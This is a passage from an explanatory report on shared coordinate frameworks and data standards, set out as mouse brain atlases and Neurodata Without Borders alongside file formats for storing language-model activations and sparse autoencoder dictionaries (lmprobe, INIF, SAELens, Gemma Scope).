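*A neuroscientist's guide to using murine brain atlases* calls the CCF the most detailed and commonly used three-dimensional atlas of the mouse brain. Scopus, a citation database, lists 836 citations of the paper by Wang and colleagues. The BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network, a large American consortium, maps its mouse data to the CCF. The European research infrastructure EBRAINS also uses it as its mouse reference, according to *A guide to the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network data ecosystem*. The Institute did not write registration software for outside users, but other groups built their own for many kinds of microscope and for MRI scans.

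A common space helps researchers compare recordings. For example, Nick Steinmetz, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, and colleagues recorded neurons at hundreds of sites while mice chose between images, and found that more of the brain took part than they had realised. In the Allen Institute's *A new high resolution 3D map of the whole mouse brain* (2020), Steinmetz credits the CCF with making it possible to see where all the recording sites were.

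The Allen Institute's *Allen Impact* reports more than 3,000 visiting researchers a day from over 100 countries, but this covers all the Institute's data, not just the atlas. There is better evidence of reuse for a related project, the Allen Brain Observatory, a standardised survey of neurons in the mouse visual system. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) reports that 104 papers and preprints had reused the Observatory's first two data sets by the end of 2022, with first authors at 50 institutions. It also reports that researchers had reused 28 of the 150 data sets in CRCNS, a neuroscience repository that accepts data in any format. The Observatory's data sets are much larger than those of a typical laboratory, so the common format can explain only part of the difference.

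### The cost, and the case for a single institute

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, committed $100 million in seed money for the Allen Institute and its atlas, according to the Institute's *Paul G. Allen Commits $100 Million to Brain Research* (2003). Choi's *Scientists welcome billionaire's brain project* reported a plan to finish the atlas within five years. The Allen Institute (2006) announced its completion after three.

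The gene atlas cost $41 million, according to Drug Discovery News' *3-D map of mouse brain gene expression*, or about $2,000 per gene. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Microsoft Co-Founder Unveils ‘Brain Atlas’* (2006) credits 80 researchers at the Institute, while The Scientist reports more than 100 at several institutions. They produced 85 million images, which BioWorld put at 600 terabytes. The third version of the CCF used brain images the Institute already had from an earlier project, and took another three years of data collection and drawing. Later work has cost more. GeekWire reports that the Institute is leading a five-year effort to classify human brain cells, with $173 million from the U.S. government's BRAIN Initiative.

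The atlas was first planned as a consortium. Xconomy's *Allan Jones, the Force Behind Paul Allen’s Vision for Brain Science* (2012) reports that the plan was to fund academic centres around the United States when Jones, who later ran the Institute, joined in April 2003. About a month later, Allen rejected the plan because it would be too hard to combine the pieces from several sites, and asked for "something brick-and-mortar here in Seattle".

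A single employer could dictate the strain and age of the mice, the hour of collection, the thickness of the slices and the stain, all of which independent laboratories would have had to negotiate. It could also pay people to do repetitive work that rarely leads to an academic paper of their own. Independent laboratories had less reason to cooperate. In *The past, present and future of neuroscience data sharing*, Martone (2024) recalls that neuroscientists at first resisted sharing their data and had few incentives to do it. Martone followed up on 18 repositories and found that at least four that were open in 2014 had closed by 2023.

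The Institute had outside help. Several of Lein's co-authors were at Baylor College of Medicine, and the staining method was adapted from an existing one. The cell census has also shown that a consortium can produce consistent data, but its members already had a finished coordinate framework to map their results to. Agreeing on a framework was probably the hard part for a consortium.

Jones told Xconomy that neuroscientists' attitude to the Institute changed from "who are these guys?" to "we love your data". The change took several years and depended on the Institute giving its data away.

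### Two atlases, two motor cortices

Many neuroscientists use another atlas, by George Paxinos and Keith Franklin, and a lot of older research refers to it. The two atlases often have different names for the same place. The primary visual cortex is "V1" in the Paxinos and Franklin atlas and "VISp" in the Allen atlas, and the primary motor cortex is "M1" in the first and "MOp" in the second. The regions themselves also differ, so a table for converting the names is not enough.

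Chon, Vanselow and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced and unified anatomical labeling for a common mouse brain atlas*, transferred the Franklin–Paxinos labels to the Allen template and measured how far the regions overlap, using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (volume of region A + volume of region B)

A score of 1 means the regions coincide, and a score of 0 means they do not overlap. Chon and colleagues also compared the Franklin–Paxinos labels with the Allen Reference Atlas, the Institute's older atlas, which anatomists drew on slices of a single brain.

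| Region | Franklin–Paxinos and CCF version 3 | Franklin–Paxinos and older Allen atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Isocortex | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Motor cortex | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Primary motor cortex | 0.49 | 0.69 |

If two regions are the same size, a score of 0.49 means that about half of each lies outside the other. A paper that places a cell in the "primary motor cortex" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the atlas. Atlases sometimes disagree even about which of the brain's largest divisions a group of cells belongs to. Chon and colleagues assign one group to the extended amygdala, part of the basal forebrain, while the CCF places a large portion of that group in the hypothalamus.

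Chon and colleagues attribute such differences to individual anatomists' judgement, tissue preparation, mouse strain and normal variation. They aligned the Franklin–Paxinos labels partly by hand and adjusted some borders, and this work may have caused part of the measured disagreement. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the older Allen atlas went through the same comparison and scored much higher on the primary motor cortex.

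### Labels that changed their meaning

The older Allen atlas and the newer CCF share a list of region names but place the regions differently. Chon and colleagues found that the border between the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, had shifted "dramatically". The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis has several subdivisions in the older atlas and none in the CCF, although the subdivisions play different roles in anxiety and social behaviour. A result recorded under one of these subdivisions has no exactly matching region in the CCF.

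The Institute has also revised the annotation without changing the template's version number. *DeMBA*, an atlas of the developing mouse brain, uses both the 2017 and 2022 editions of the CCF labels because the later edition has more detail in the hippocampus and olfactory bulb. A researcher reading an old region label therefore needs to know the annotation edition as well as the template version.

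The attempt to unify the atlases also created an ambiguity. Chon and colleagues gave each Franklin–Paxinos region the Allen identification number of its CCF counterpart, if it had one, even when the borders disagreed significantly. The same number can now refer to two different volumes of tissue, much as the number 8460 refers to unrelated features in different dictionaries.

Wang and colleagues defend the new borders. Earlier anatomists drew borders on slices cut in one direction, which made the regions jagged when viewed from another. They also drew the borders within the cortex as straight lines from the surface inwards, though the cortex is curved. Wang and colleagues worked in three dimensions with several kinds of data, which they report rarely conflicted, and then only over small differences in the position of a border. The CCF has fewer structures than the older atlas, mainly because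 drawing borders took so much labour and partly because some borders lacked enough evidence.

This is a good argument for the method, but it does not establish where each border belongs. Chon and colleagues point out that the somatosensory cortex has a layer 4 and the motor cortex does not, and that the older border fits the layer markers better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their anatomists combined the evidence subjectively and that they did not systematically validate every region.

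They also reply, more usefully, that the coordinates do not depend on the labels. A researcher who stores a cell's position in the template can apply a new annotation later or ignore the regions. Julie Harris, one of the senior authors, told the Allen Institute that atlases should be "evolving and living resources". Such updates do little harm to findings stored with coordinates, but many older papers give only a region name.

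### Errors in the map itself

Registration also limits how precise a position can be. Chon and colleagues tested their procedure on 13 landmarks in six brains and found an average error of 65 µm, with a spread of 40 µm. That is more than six voxels in the 10 µm template and at least twice the thickness of layer 6b, the deepest layer of the cortex. Wang and colleagues calculated the volume of each structure in all 1,675 brains. Whole-brain volume varied by about 5%, but the volumes of long, thin structures such as layer 6b varied by up to 87%. They cannot tell how much of this variation is biological and how much comes from registration.

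The template is about 15% larger than the average of the brains that went into it, because its size was matched to the single brain used for the older atlas. Wang and colleagues note that this is close to the size of a living mouse brain, since the chemicals that preserve tissue also shrink it. But they don't know how the template relates to landmarks on the skull, so they advise against using it to aim electrodes in surgery. Matching the older atlas also cut off the front of the olfactory bulb and the back of the cerebellum and medulla. Piluso, Verasztó and colleagues have since added these areas, along with missing layers of the cerebellum, in *An extended and improved CCFv3 annotation and Nissl atlas* (2025).

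The atlas and its template describe young adult mice of one strain. The mice used to build the template averaged 77 days old, and developmental neuroscientists have had to build separate templates for younger brains. Other strains may also need their own templates. *In vivo microscopic voxel-based morphometry with a brain template* provides one for each of four common strains. Lein and colleagues present the gene atlas as a baseline for comparison with other ages, species and diseases, but they describe it as an incomplete snapshot, partly because the activity of many genes changes with the time of day.

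### Which AI models share a body plan

A shared coordinate space works when the specimens share a body plan. Every healthy mouse has a motor cortex next to its somatosensory cortex, and neighbouring points in one brain correspond to neighbouring points in another, so a smooth warp can align the two brains.

Copies of one AI model meet this condition better than inbred mice do. Two downloads of the same Gemma-2-2B weights have the same layers, the same directions, and the same neurons in the same order, so an address from one is valid in the other without registration. A fine-tuned version keeps the neuron order, so the coordinates still apply, but the labels need to be tested again.

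Models trained separately share at most their overall structure. Two models with the same architecture both have a layer 17 with an attention part and an MLP, but they started from different random weights, and nothing in training assigns a given role to a given neuron. The order of the neurons in an MLP is as arbitrary as the order of the features in a sparse autoencoder. Neuron 500 is no closer to neuron 501 than to neuron 9,000, so there are no neighbourhoods for a smooth warp to preserve. If the architectures differ, the number of layers and the length of the activations may differ too.

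Methods such as Atlas-Alignment therefore have to match models by their responses to the same text. Even two dictionaries for one model can differ, so each match between models is a separate finding with its own evidence and margin of error. A common coordinate framework is realistic for one model, its copies and, with testing, its fine-tunes. For separately trained models, a standard can record proposed matches, but it cannot supply the shared space that mice get from their biology.

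## Storing activations and learned dictionaries

An address in a model is valid in every copy of that model, but researchers still need an agreed way to store the numbers they find there. Most of these numbers belong to activations or learned dictionaries, and activations take up far more space.

To interpret the numbers in an array file, a reader needs to know the number type, the meaning of each axis, the input text and tokens, the exact weights, and where in the model the researcher took the measurements. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, gives the repository and revision of each 16-bit model and file hashes for a 4-bit one. A hash does not show which file the 4-bit version was converted from, and the researchers could not confirm that it came from the same revision as the 16-bit version. They therefore could not attribute differences between the two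 to quantisation alone.

### How large the files get

The size of an activation file is the product of five numbers:

bytes = prompts × tokens per prompt × layers × numbers per activation × bytes per number

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each through a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, such as Llama 3.1 8B. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, storing one activation per token at each layer takes 10,000 × 200 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 524 GB.

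| What the researcher keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Every token, every layer | 524 GB |
| Every token, one layer | 16.4 GB |
| Last token, every layer | 2.6 GB |
| Last token, one layer | 82 MB |

These figures cover only the residual stream. Storing the attention and MLP outputs as well would triple them. Larger models need more space for each text. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that all three kinds of activation from one 1,500-token text take up 5.9 GB in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation.

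Many probes need only the last token's activations, because attention lets that position draw on everything before it. Keeping only that token makes the file 200 times smaller here, but it can discard activations that matter. For the Dallas prompt, a last-token file would omit the activations behind the Texas step, which are one position earlier, at "Dallas". There is little reason to save space for a single prompt, since the activations for all 11 tokens and 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B fit in 1.3 MB.

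Training a dictionary takes billions of activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report saving about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations. At 32 bits per number, 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 110 terabytes. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage therefore suits teams that retrain dictionaries with different settings, but not those that already know the right settings or lack the disk space.

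*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) finds that a training run can replay a smaller set of activations several times, which cuts storage by a factor of 8 to 64. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, can reduce storage by rounding activations to 8-bit integers and compressing them. A file of rounded activations must also contain the scale that converts the integers back into activations.

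A third option is to store only the active features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) does this for 24 million tokens in about 12 GB per layer, using Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. Raw 16-bit activations of the same width as the residual stream would take about 111 GB per layer. But the smaller file depends on one dictionary and omits whatever that dictionary fails to capture, so nobody can use it to test a different dictionary.

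A trained dictionary is much smaller than the activations used to train it. The encoder and decoder arrays of a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 features for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B take about 300 MB at 32 bits per value. The 4 billion activations used to train it take about 37 terabytes. Cross-layer transcoders are larger because their features also write to later layers, so a model with 26 layers needs 351 decoder arrays instead of 26.

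### lmprobe: an index and its shards

Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations as raw bytes, which suits a team with its own software. Outsiders need to know the number format, because reading 32-bit numbers as 16-bit ones produces twice as many numbers, nearly all of them wrong. lmprobe, an open-source library for building text classifiers from activations, has a format meant for sharing. Its specification is meant to let researchers who have never used the library write their own loading code.

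A data set in version 2.0 of the format has an index and shards. The index is a table in Parquet, a file format for large tables, with one row per prompt. Each row contains the text, a class label, the number of tokens and two integers, "shard_index" and "row_offset". The shards are SafeTensors files that contain the activations, with separate files for each layer.

The index header describes the whole data set. It gives the model's name and commit hash, the layers, the length and number type of each activation, and the patterns for building file names. A provenance block records the creation date and the versions of lmprobe, Python, Transformers and other software. A reader could use these versions to tell whether a data set was made before or after a change like the one in Transformers 4.54.

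Suppose a laboratory publishes activations from Gemma-2-2B in this format, and the row for the Dallas prompt has a shard index of 3 and a row offset of 117. To get the activation in layer 17, a program takes these steps:

1. It finds the prompt in the index and reads the two numbers.
2. It puts the layer and shard numbers into the file pattern, which gives "tensors/hidden_layer017_shard003.safetensors".
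3. It puts the layer number into the key pattern, which gives "hidden.layer_17", the name of the array in that file.
4. It reads row 117 of the array.

The result is the activation at "is", because the two numbers in the index always give the location of the last token's activation. To get the one at "Dallas", the program looks up entry 9 in each of two optional columns, which list a shard and a row for every token. These columns exist only if the publisher stored full sequences. By default, lmprobe pools activations before saving them, reducing each prompt to one activation per layer, according to its *HuggingFace Activation Datasets*.

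The arrangement can save a lot of downloading. The specification gives an example with 7,660 prompts and 126 layers of 16,384 numbers each. By the formula above, the full data set would take about 4.6 TB, but a researcher can download just the last-token activations for one layer, which take 0.5 GB.

The largest gap in the lmprobe format is that it has no field specifying whether "layer 17" means the residual stream before or after that layer. The two are easy to confuse because the list of hidden states in Hugging Face Transformers begins with the embeddings, so entry 17 is the stream before layer 17. The model card for *olmo 3 7b think saes*, a set of dictionaries for an open model, explains that layer L means entry L + 1.

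The format also has smaller gaps. It records the number type of the stored file but not the precision at which the model ran, so a 32-bit file may contain the results of a 16-bit run. It covers hidden states and the highest output scores, but not attention or MLP outputs. A shard can't be matched to its model or prompts without the index. Neurodata Without Borders avoids this problem by keeping recordings and their descriptions in one file.

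As of November 2026, the library's latest release was 0.10.3, from April. Only version 2.0 of the data format has documentation. The specification describes the earlier versions as "never used by anyone important".

### INIF: notes on each token

The *INterpretability Interchange Format (INIF)*, from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), is a format for a model's input and output text, with notes attached to the tokens. NDIF runs large models for outside researchers. An INIF document contains metadata about the model and software, a list of token sequences that several texts share, and the texts, called samples. Each sample can have five kinds of content.

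| Field | Content | Possible use for the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| tokens | Each token's text and vocabulary number, with optional extra values | "Dallas", with a score from a Texas probe |
| annotations | Named ranges for labels that may recur | "city", from position 9 up to but not including 10 |
| texts | Messages or plain inputs, with their start and end | The whole prompt, as "text_0" |
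| spans | Other named ranges of positions | "subject", covering the words before "is" |
| scores | Results of an evaluation | The scorer's name, the value and the answer "Austin" |

The extra values can include token probabilities, probe scores or logit lens output. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest there. The format's overview gives examples of extra values but no fixed list of names, so two laboratories could store the same probe score under different names.

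INIF can import logs from Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. A researcher could convert the log of a geography test, select the questions the model got wrong, and attach probe scores to the city names in them. The record would then contain both the model's behaviour and the internal measurements. For behaviour, lmprobe's format provides only for a class label and output scores.

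Plain INIF files are in JSON, which stores numbers as text. At ten characters per number, one activation from Gemma-2-2B would take about 23 KB, compared with 4.6 KB at 16 bits per number. The format therefore suits a few values per token better than whole activations. For large collections, NDIF provides an indexed archive that compresses each sample separately and keeps a short preview of it uncompressed. A program can browse the previews, open one sample without unpacking the others, or add samples while an experiment is still running.

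INIF's only release as of late November 2026 is version 0.0.1, and NDIF warns that the programming interface may change without notice. The design in the project's repository already differs from the release. In version 0.0.1, a token with a negative number refers to a shared sequence, and labels such as "city" are attached to each token. In the newer design, a reference has no number, the field that normally contains the token's text holds the sequence's identifier, and labels are in the annotations.

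A program written for version 0.0.1 could therefore read the identifier as a word in the prompt. If the shared sequence stood for the first five tokens of the Dallas prompt, the program would count them as one and place "Dallas" at position 5 instead of 9. The repository's installation command installs version 0.0.1, although the examples below it use the newer design. The overview mentions software packages among the metadata, but not a format version. A required version field would let a program reject a file it cannot read correctly.

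### Settings that must travel with a dictionary

SAELens, a library researchers often use to train and load sparse autoencoders, stores each dictionary as a configuration file, "cfg.json", and a SafeTensors file of weights. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries are NumPy archives in folders with names like "layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_68", where 68 is the average number of active features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes their successors for the Gemma 3 models, which each come with a configuration file.

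The configuration has to specify the hook point, the place in the model that the dictionary reads from. SAELens stores this as a hook name. Version 6 dropped the separate option for the layer number because the name already contains it, according to SAELens. The options used to load the model also matter, because loading it with different ones may produce activations unlike those the dictionary was trained on. SAELens has a field for these options, and its *Training SAEs* recommends turning off one of the weight adjustments that TransformerLens can make.

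The software must also know how to prepare the activations. During training, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the decoder bias c from each activation h before encoding it, so the encoder computed:

z = f(W(h − c) + b)

Since W(h − c) + b equals Wh + (b − Wc), the published Gemma Scope weights use b − Wc as the encoder bias, and users can feed in h directly. SAELens has a setting, "apply_b_dec_to_input", for dictionaries that still need c subtracted from h. A program that turns it on for Gemma Scope weights subtracts Wc twice and computes the wrong feature strengths without an error message.

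Normalisation causes similar errors. The typical size of activations varies by orders of magnitude between layers, so Lieberum and colleagues divided them by a fixed number during training, then rescaled the published weights so that users don't have to normalise activations themselves. Suppose that number is 50, and a feature with a threshold of 4 would have a strength of 12 on some token. If a program still divides the activation by 50, the strength falls to about 0.24 (ignoring biases), which is below the threshold, so the feature appears to be off. The opposite error, feeding full-size activations to weights that need normalised ones, can switch on many features that should be off.

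The activation function f determines which features count as active. ReLU keeps every positive value. JumpReLU, which both Gemma Scope collections use, keeps a value only if it exceeds the feature's learned threshold. With a threshold of 1.2, a value of 0.8 becomes 0 under JumpReLU but stays 0.8 under ReLU. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists one dictionary's architecture as "jumprelu" and its activation function as "relu". A program that relied on the activation function field would report too many active features.

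The same page lists the data set as "monology/pile-uncopyrighted", a public collection of text, but Lieberum and colleagues trained on text like that used to train the first Gemma models. The field may refer to the text Neuronpedia used for its example passages. Separate fields for training text and example text would make this clear.

A description of the training data should also specify which tokens the researchers left out. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the markers for the beginning and end of a text. *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, a post by ShayanShamsi on Hugging Face, describes running a Gemma Scope dictionary with an average of 68 active features on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The first token had 5,245 features with a strength above 1, while the other counts in the post ranged from 56 to 152. The first token was probably the beginning marker, which the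 dictionary was not trained on. Using the instruction-tuned model may also have contributed, but it would not explain why one token differed so much from the rest.

*ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, a 2026 release, avoids this kind of confusion. It contains directions from independent component analysis, an older statistical method. Its configuration records the revision of the text data set, the number of tokens, the random seed, and the version and hash of a file of text-handling rules. It also records that the software adds a beginning marker to each text but excludes that marker from the fitting data.

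McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries for instruction-tuned models by continuing to train the base models' dictionaries on chat data. Each feature in a chat dictionary therefore began as the feature with the same number in the base dictionary, so recording the parent dictionary would be useful. They also trained some dictionaries with several random seeds, which lets users test whether a feature reappears when the seed changes.

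### Loaders in place of a common format

Developers have mostly handled the different dictionary formats by writing loaders, programs that convert one format into another. SAELens accepts custom loaders for other libraries' files, and the Rust library candle_mi reads both SAELens files and Gemma Scope archives. Loaders let each team keep its format, but someone has to write and maintain one for each new layout. *ProbeSAE*, another 2026 release, uses two layouts in one collection, with different names for the configuration and weights depending on the model family. If a file lacks a setting, the loader's author has to find it elsewhere and write it into the code, where users are unlikely to look.

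Settings written in prose are also easy to get wrong. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* is the card for dictionaries trained on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but it describes the dictionaries in one folder as trained on the 270-million-parameter model. Its sample code requests layer 12 from a folder that, according to McDougall and colleagues, covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 of the larger model. The dictionaries for the smaller model do include layer 12, so the text was probably copied from that model's card. A program could have caught both errors by comparing the card with the configuration files.

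| Format | Can express | Cannot express | Used by | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lmprobe 2.0 | Hidden states for each prompt, exact weights, software versions | Attention and MLP outputs; whether a layer number means before or after the layer | Users of the lmprobe library | None documented |
| INIF | Tokens, named ranges, evaluation scores, a few values per token | Whole activations, except as bulky text | Designed for NDIF's tools, including NNsight and nnterp | A JSON schema that general-purpose validators can use |
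| SAELens files | Dictionary weights, hook name, normalisation, activation function | Activations from particular prompts | SAELens users, candle_mi, the OLMo 3 dictionaries | None documented |
| Gemma Scope files | Weights of sparse autoencoders and transcoders; in the second release, also a configuration for each | Activations from particular prompts | Neuronpedia, SAELens, candle_mi | None documented |

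An auditor who wants to measure feature 8460 at "Dallas" without running the model needs the activations from an lmprobe data set and the dictionary from Gemma Scope. The activation file gives the location as layer 17, and the dictionary gives it as "blocks.17.hook_resid_post", the residual stream after that layer. If the publisher of the activations used Hugging Face's numbering, the file contains the stream before layer 17 instead. SAELens accepts any array of the right length, and residual stream activations have the same length in every layer, so it would run and return a plausible but wrong strength. A validator could catch this error automatically only if both files recorded the location in the same way.

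## Neurodata Without Borders: one file format for many kinds of recording

Neurophysiologists, who record the activity of nerve cells, also collect large arrays of numbers that mean little without a description of where and how they were measured. Their shared format, Neurodata Without Borders (NWB), stores the measurements from one experimental session in a single file, together with the facts needed to interpret them.

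### From laboratory formats to a standard

One experiment may record voltages from electrodes, film an animal and log its responses. Rübel, Dougherty and colleagues (2016) report in *Methods for Specifying Scientific Data Standards and Modeling Relationships* that neuroscientists often handle tens of formats in a single experiment, some of which only proprietary software can open. Laboratories also name and arrange their files in their own ways. Teeters, Godfrey and colleagues (2015) explain in *Neurodata Without Borders* that a program that reads one laboratory's data therefore usually fails on another's, even when both used the same recording technique.

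Teeters and colleagues describe the pilot project that produced the first version of the format. The project ran from July 2014 to July 2015, with three full-time staff (two software developers and a neuroscience data specialist) and part-time collaborators at five institutions. The team started from real experiments rather than a general theory of data. At a meeting in November 2014, experimenters presented their studies, and the team began listing every measurement and description a reader of each study would need. Outside experts presented eleven existing systems for storing or processing such data.

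Four of the eleven used HDF5, and the team chose it too. HDF5 is a container format that works like a file system inside a file, with groups, which resemble folders, and datasets, which are arrays. Users can attach short notes, called attributes, to either. HDF5 runs on all major operating systems and comes with a free viewer for browsing files. The team's starting point for arranging the groups and datasets was Orca, a format from the Allen Institute.

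The March 2015 prototype had separate documentation and software, nothing checked that they agreed, and the documentation turned out to be incomplete. Developers of analysis tools told the team they were reluctant to adopt a standard that left anything to interpretation. Any change to the format also meant rewriting the software. The team responded with a specification language, in which one machine-readable file defines the whole format. The software reads that file and checks new data against it.

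The first version was still unreliable. In *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science*, Rübel, Tritt and colleagues (2022) write that it was hard to use because it "lacked generality" and had no rigorous software strategy. They redesigned it between 2017 and 2019 and released NWB 2.0 in January 2019.

### How the format works

Version 2 separates four things that the prototype had mixed together: the language for writing schemas, the schema itself, the storage format, and the libraries for reading and writing files. Developers can change one of these without rewriting the rest. For example, besides HDF5, NWB now supports Zarr, which splits arrays into pieces that suit cloud storage. The two official libraries, PyNWB for Python and MatNWB for MATLAB, can read each other's files.

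The schema consists of data types. The most basic type for measurements is TimeSeries, which suits anything sampled over time. It contains the values, their unit, and either a time for every sample or a starting time and a sampling rate. With a rate, a program calculates the time of sample i, counting from 0:

time = starting time + i / rate

If recording began at 2 seconds and the rate is 30,000 samples per second, sample 45,000 was taken at 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 seconds. Recording devices usually save whole numbers, so the type also has a conversion factor. With a factor of 0.195 microvolts, a stored value of 200 means 39 microvolts.

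More specific types build on TimeSeries. ElectricalSeries, for voltages from electrodes in the brain, inherits all the fields of TimeSeries and adds a required link to a table of electrodes. A program that can plot any TimeSeries can therefore also plot these voltages, even if it has no code written for ElectricalSeries. All the series in a file use the same clock, so a researcher can look up what the animal was doing when a cell fired.

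Every file must also have an identifier, a session description and a session start time. Other required fields depend on the types in the file.

Raw and processed data go into separate groups, because processing involves choices that another researcher might make differently. Spike sorting is an example. An electrode picks up electrical pulses, or spikes, from several nearby neurons, and a program assigns each spike to a neuron. De Vries and colleagues describe a test of six such programs on one session from the Allen Brain Observatory. Over 1,000 supposed neurons appeared in only one program's output, while 73 appeared in the output of five or more. Simulations suggested that most of the neurons on which the programs' outputs differed were false positives. A researcher who has the raw voltages can sort the spikes again, just as one who has raw activations can try another dictionary.

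Two programs check finished files. The validator reports missing fields and values of the wrong type. NWB Inspector looks for departures from recommended practice that the schema allows, such as a missing age for the animal or an array that seems to have time on the wrong axis.

### What a mouse recording contains

*A detailed behavioral, videographic, and neural dataset on object recognition in mice* (Rodgers, 2022) describes an experiment in which one group of mice learned to tell concave shapes from convex ones with their whiskers. The mice licked a pipe on the left for concave and on the right for convex. A second group only had to detect a shape. In 44 sessions across the two groups, Rodgers also used a probe with 64 recording sites to record from the brain area that processes touch from the whiskers. A file from one of these sessions has the following main parts.

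| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| General information | The session, the mouse and the equipment |
| Electrodes | A row for each recording site on the probe |
| Acquisition | Raw voltages from 64 channels, 30,000 times a second |
| Processing | Results calculated from the recordings, such as the angle of each whisker |
| Trials | A row for each trial, with its times, shape and outcome |
| Units | The spike times of each neuron identified by spike sorting |

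The raw voltages take up most of the space. At two bytes per number, 64 channels produce 3.84 MB a second, or about 10.6 GB in an average session of 46 minutes.

The electrode table links each recording channel to its site in the brain. The recording system saves channels in the order of the pins on a connector, which is unrelated to where the sites are, and most sessions had at least one broken channel. Without the table, a reader could assign a signal to the wrong depth and get no error message, much like confusing two layer numbers in a model.

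Neurons fire different numbers of times, so their spike times don't fit a rectangular array. NWB instead puts all the times into one list and stores the position where each neuron's times end. Suppose one neuron fires at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 seconds and another at 0.2 and 0.7. The list is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, and the end positions are 3 and 5. To get the second neuron's spikes, a program skips the first three entries and reads through the fifth. The same arrangement would suit the active features of a sparse autoencoder, which vary in number from token to token.

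The trials table includes some trials that Rodgers suggests excluding from most analyses. To break the mouse's habits, Rodgers began every session with 45 trials that rewarded it for alternating between left and right. In some sessions, Rodgers also shone a laser into the brain for an unrelated experiment. The file identifies both kinds of trial.

The whisker videos are stored in separate files, as is common for large images. In *Multimodal dataset linking wide‐field calcium imaging to behavior changes*, each session has one NWB file, two image files and three videos. "One file" therefore often means one file for the measurements and their description, with the largest recordings in separate files.

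### Extensions

NWB lets laboratories define new data types in extensions, because nobody can anticipate every kind of experiment. Laboratories write extensions in the same language as the core schema and usually build on existing types. For example, Rübel and colleagues describe an extension for simulated neurons. Its CompartmentSeries type is a TimeSeries with an added link to a table of the parts of each simulated cell. Each extension has its own namespace, a prefix that keeps its type names distinct, so two laboratories can both define a type called "Stimulus" without a clash.

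*Unifying community-wide whole-brain imaging datasets enables robust automated neuron identification* uses an extension to Neurodata Without Borders because the core schema did not support its five-dimensional images of worm brains. The extension made it possible to publish data from several laboratories in one format.

Authors can list an extension in a public catalogue and later propose it for the core schema. NWB's technical team, a working group of likely users, and the public then review the proposal in that order. By that time, people have tried the new types on real data. Until an extension becomes part of the core, programs written for the core types can use only the fields they recognise. PyNWB reduces the problem by saving a copy of the schema, including extensions, inside each file.

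A standard for model internals could also grow through extensions. Its core might define a measurement as a model, a location in that model and an array of values. An extension for cross-layer transcoders could add the layers that each feature writes to, and older programs could still read the rest.

### Deposits and reuse

Rübel and colleagues give two figures for NWB's adoption in 2022. They mention more than 53 laboratories and research organisations in their introduction, and more than 36 laboratories in their discussion. More recent sources mostly count data sets, which are easier to verify.

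Most public NWB data is in DANDI (Distributed Archives for Neurophysiology Data Integration), an archive that opened in 2020 and requires recordings from individual cells to be in NWB format. De Vries and colleagues counted more than 100 NWB data sets there in 2023. *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive* reports more than 400, which cover more than 20 species and take up more than 350 terabytes. *NeuroDataReHack 2026*, Neurodata Without Borders' announcement of a July 2026 workshop, gives a figure of more than 450. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* reports more than 800 data sets and about 885 terabytes, but these totals include microscope images and other data in different formats.

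Some laboratories also use NWB in their daily work. *Spyglass is a framework for reproducible and shareable neuroscience research* describes analysis software that accepts raw data only in NWB. Its users have to convert their recordings before analysing them, though some recording systems can write NWB files directly.

Reuse is much harder to measure than deposits. Users had downloaded more than 8 petabytes from DANDI by 2025, about nine times what it holds, but one person can download the same file many times and never publish anything. Citation counts miss much of the reuse. Google Scholar lists five citations of a data set used to calibrate a fluorescent sensor of neural activity, but de Vries and colleagues estimate that more than 100 papers have used it. Many of those papers cite only the original article or the repository. The software company CatalystNeuro has written a tool, *find_reuse*,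 that searches papers for the identifiers of data sets in DANDI and other archives. It would give a better count, though it would still miss papers that include no identifier.

CatalystNeuro founder Benjamin Dichter writes in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience's open-data revolution is just getting started* that "comparatively few researchers" use the available data. Dichter blames a lack of awareness, technical difficulties and a culture that values new data more than existing data. The admission is credible because it goes against Dichter's financial stake in the success of NWB and DANDI.

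The clearest evidence of reuse is still the 104 papers based on the Allen Brain Observatory. De Vries and colleagues interviewed eight scientists who had written such papers. Several found it easier to download the NWB files directly than to use the Allen Institute's Python package, particularly if they worked in MATLAB. One named the NWB packaging as a reason for choosing the data. De Vries and colleagues themselves attribute the reuse to the survey's size, documentation and software, and to their training courses.

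### Who paid, and what conversion takes

Industry and private foundations paid for the first version, according to Neurodata Without Borders. In *Development of the Neurodata Without Borders*, Teeters, Godfrey and colleagues (2015) thank the Kavli Foundation, General Electric, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus, the Allen Institute, the International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility and the US National Science Foundation.

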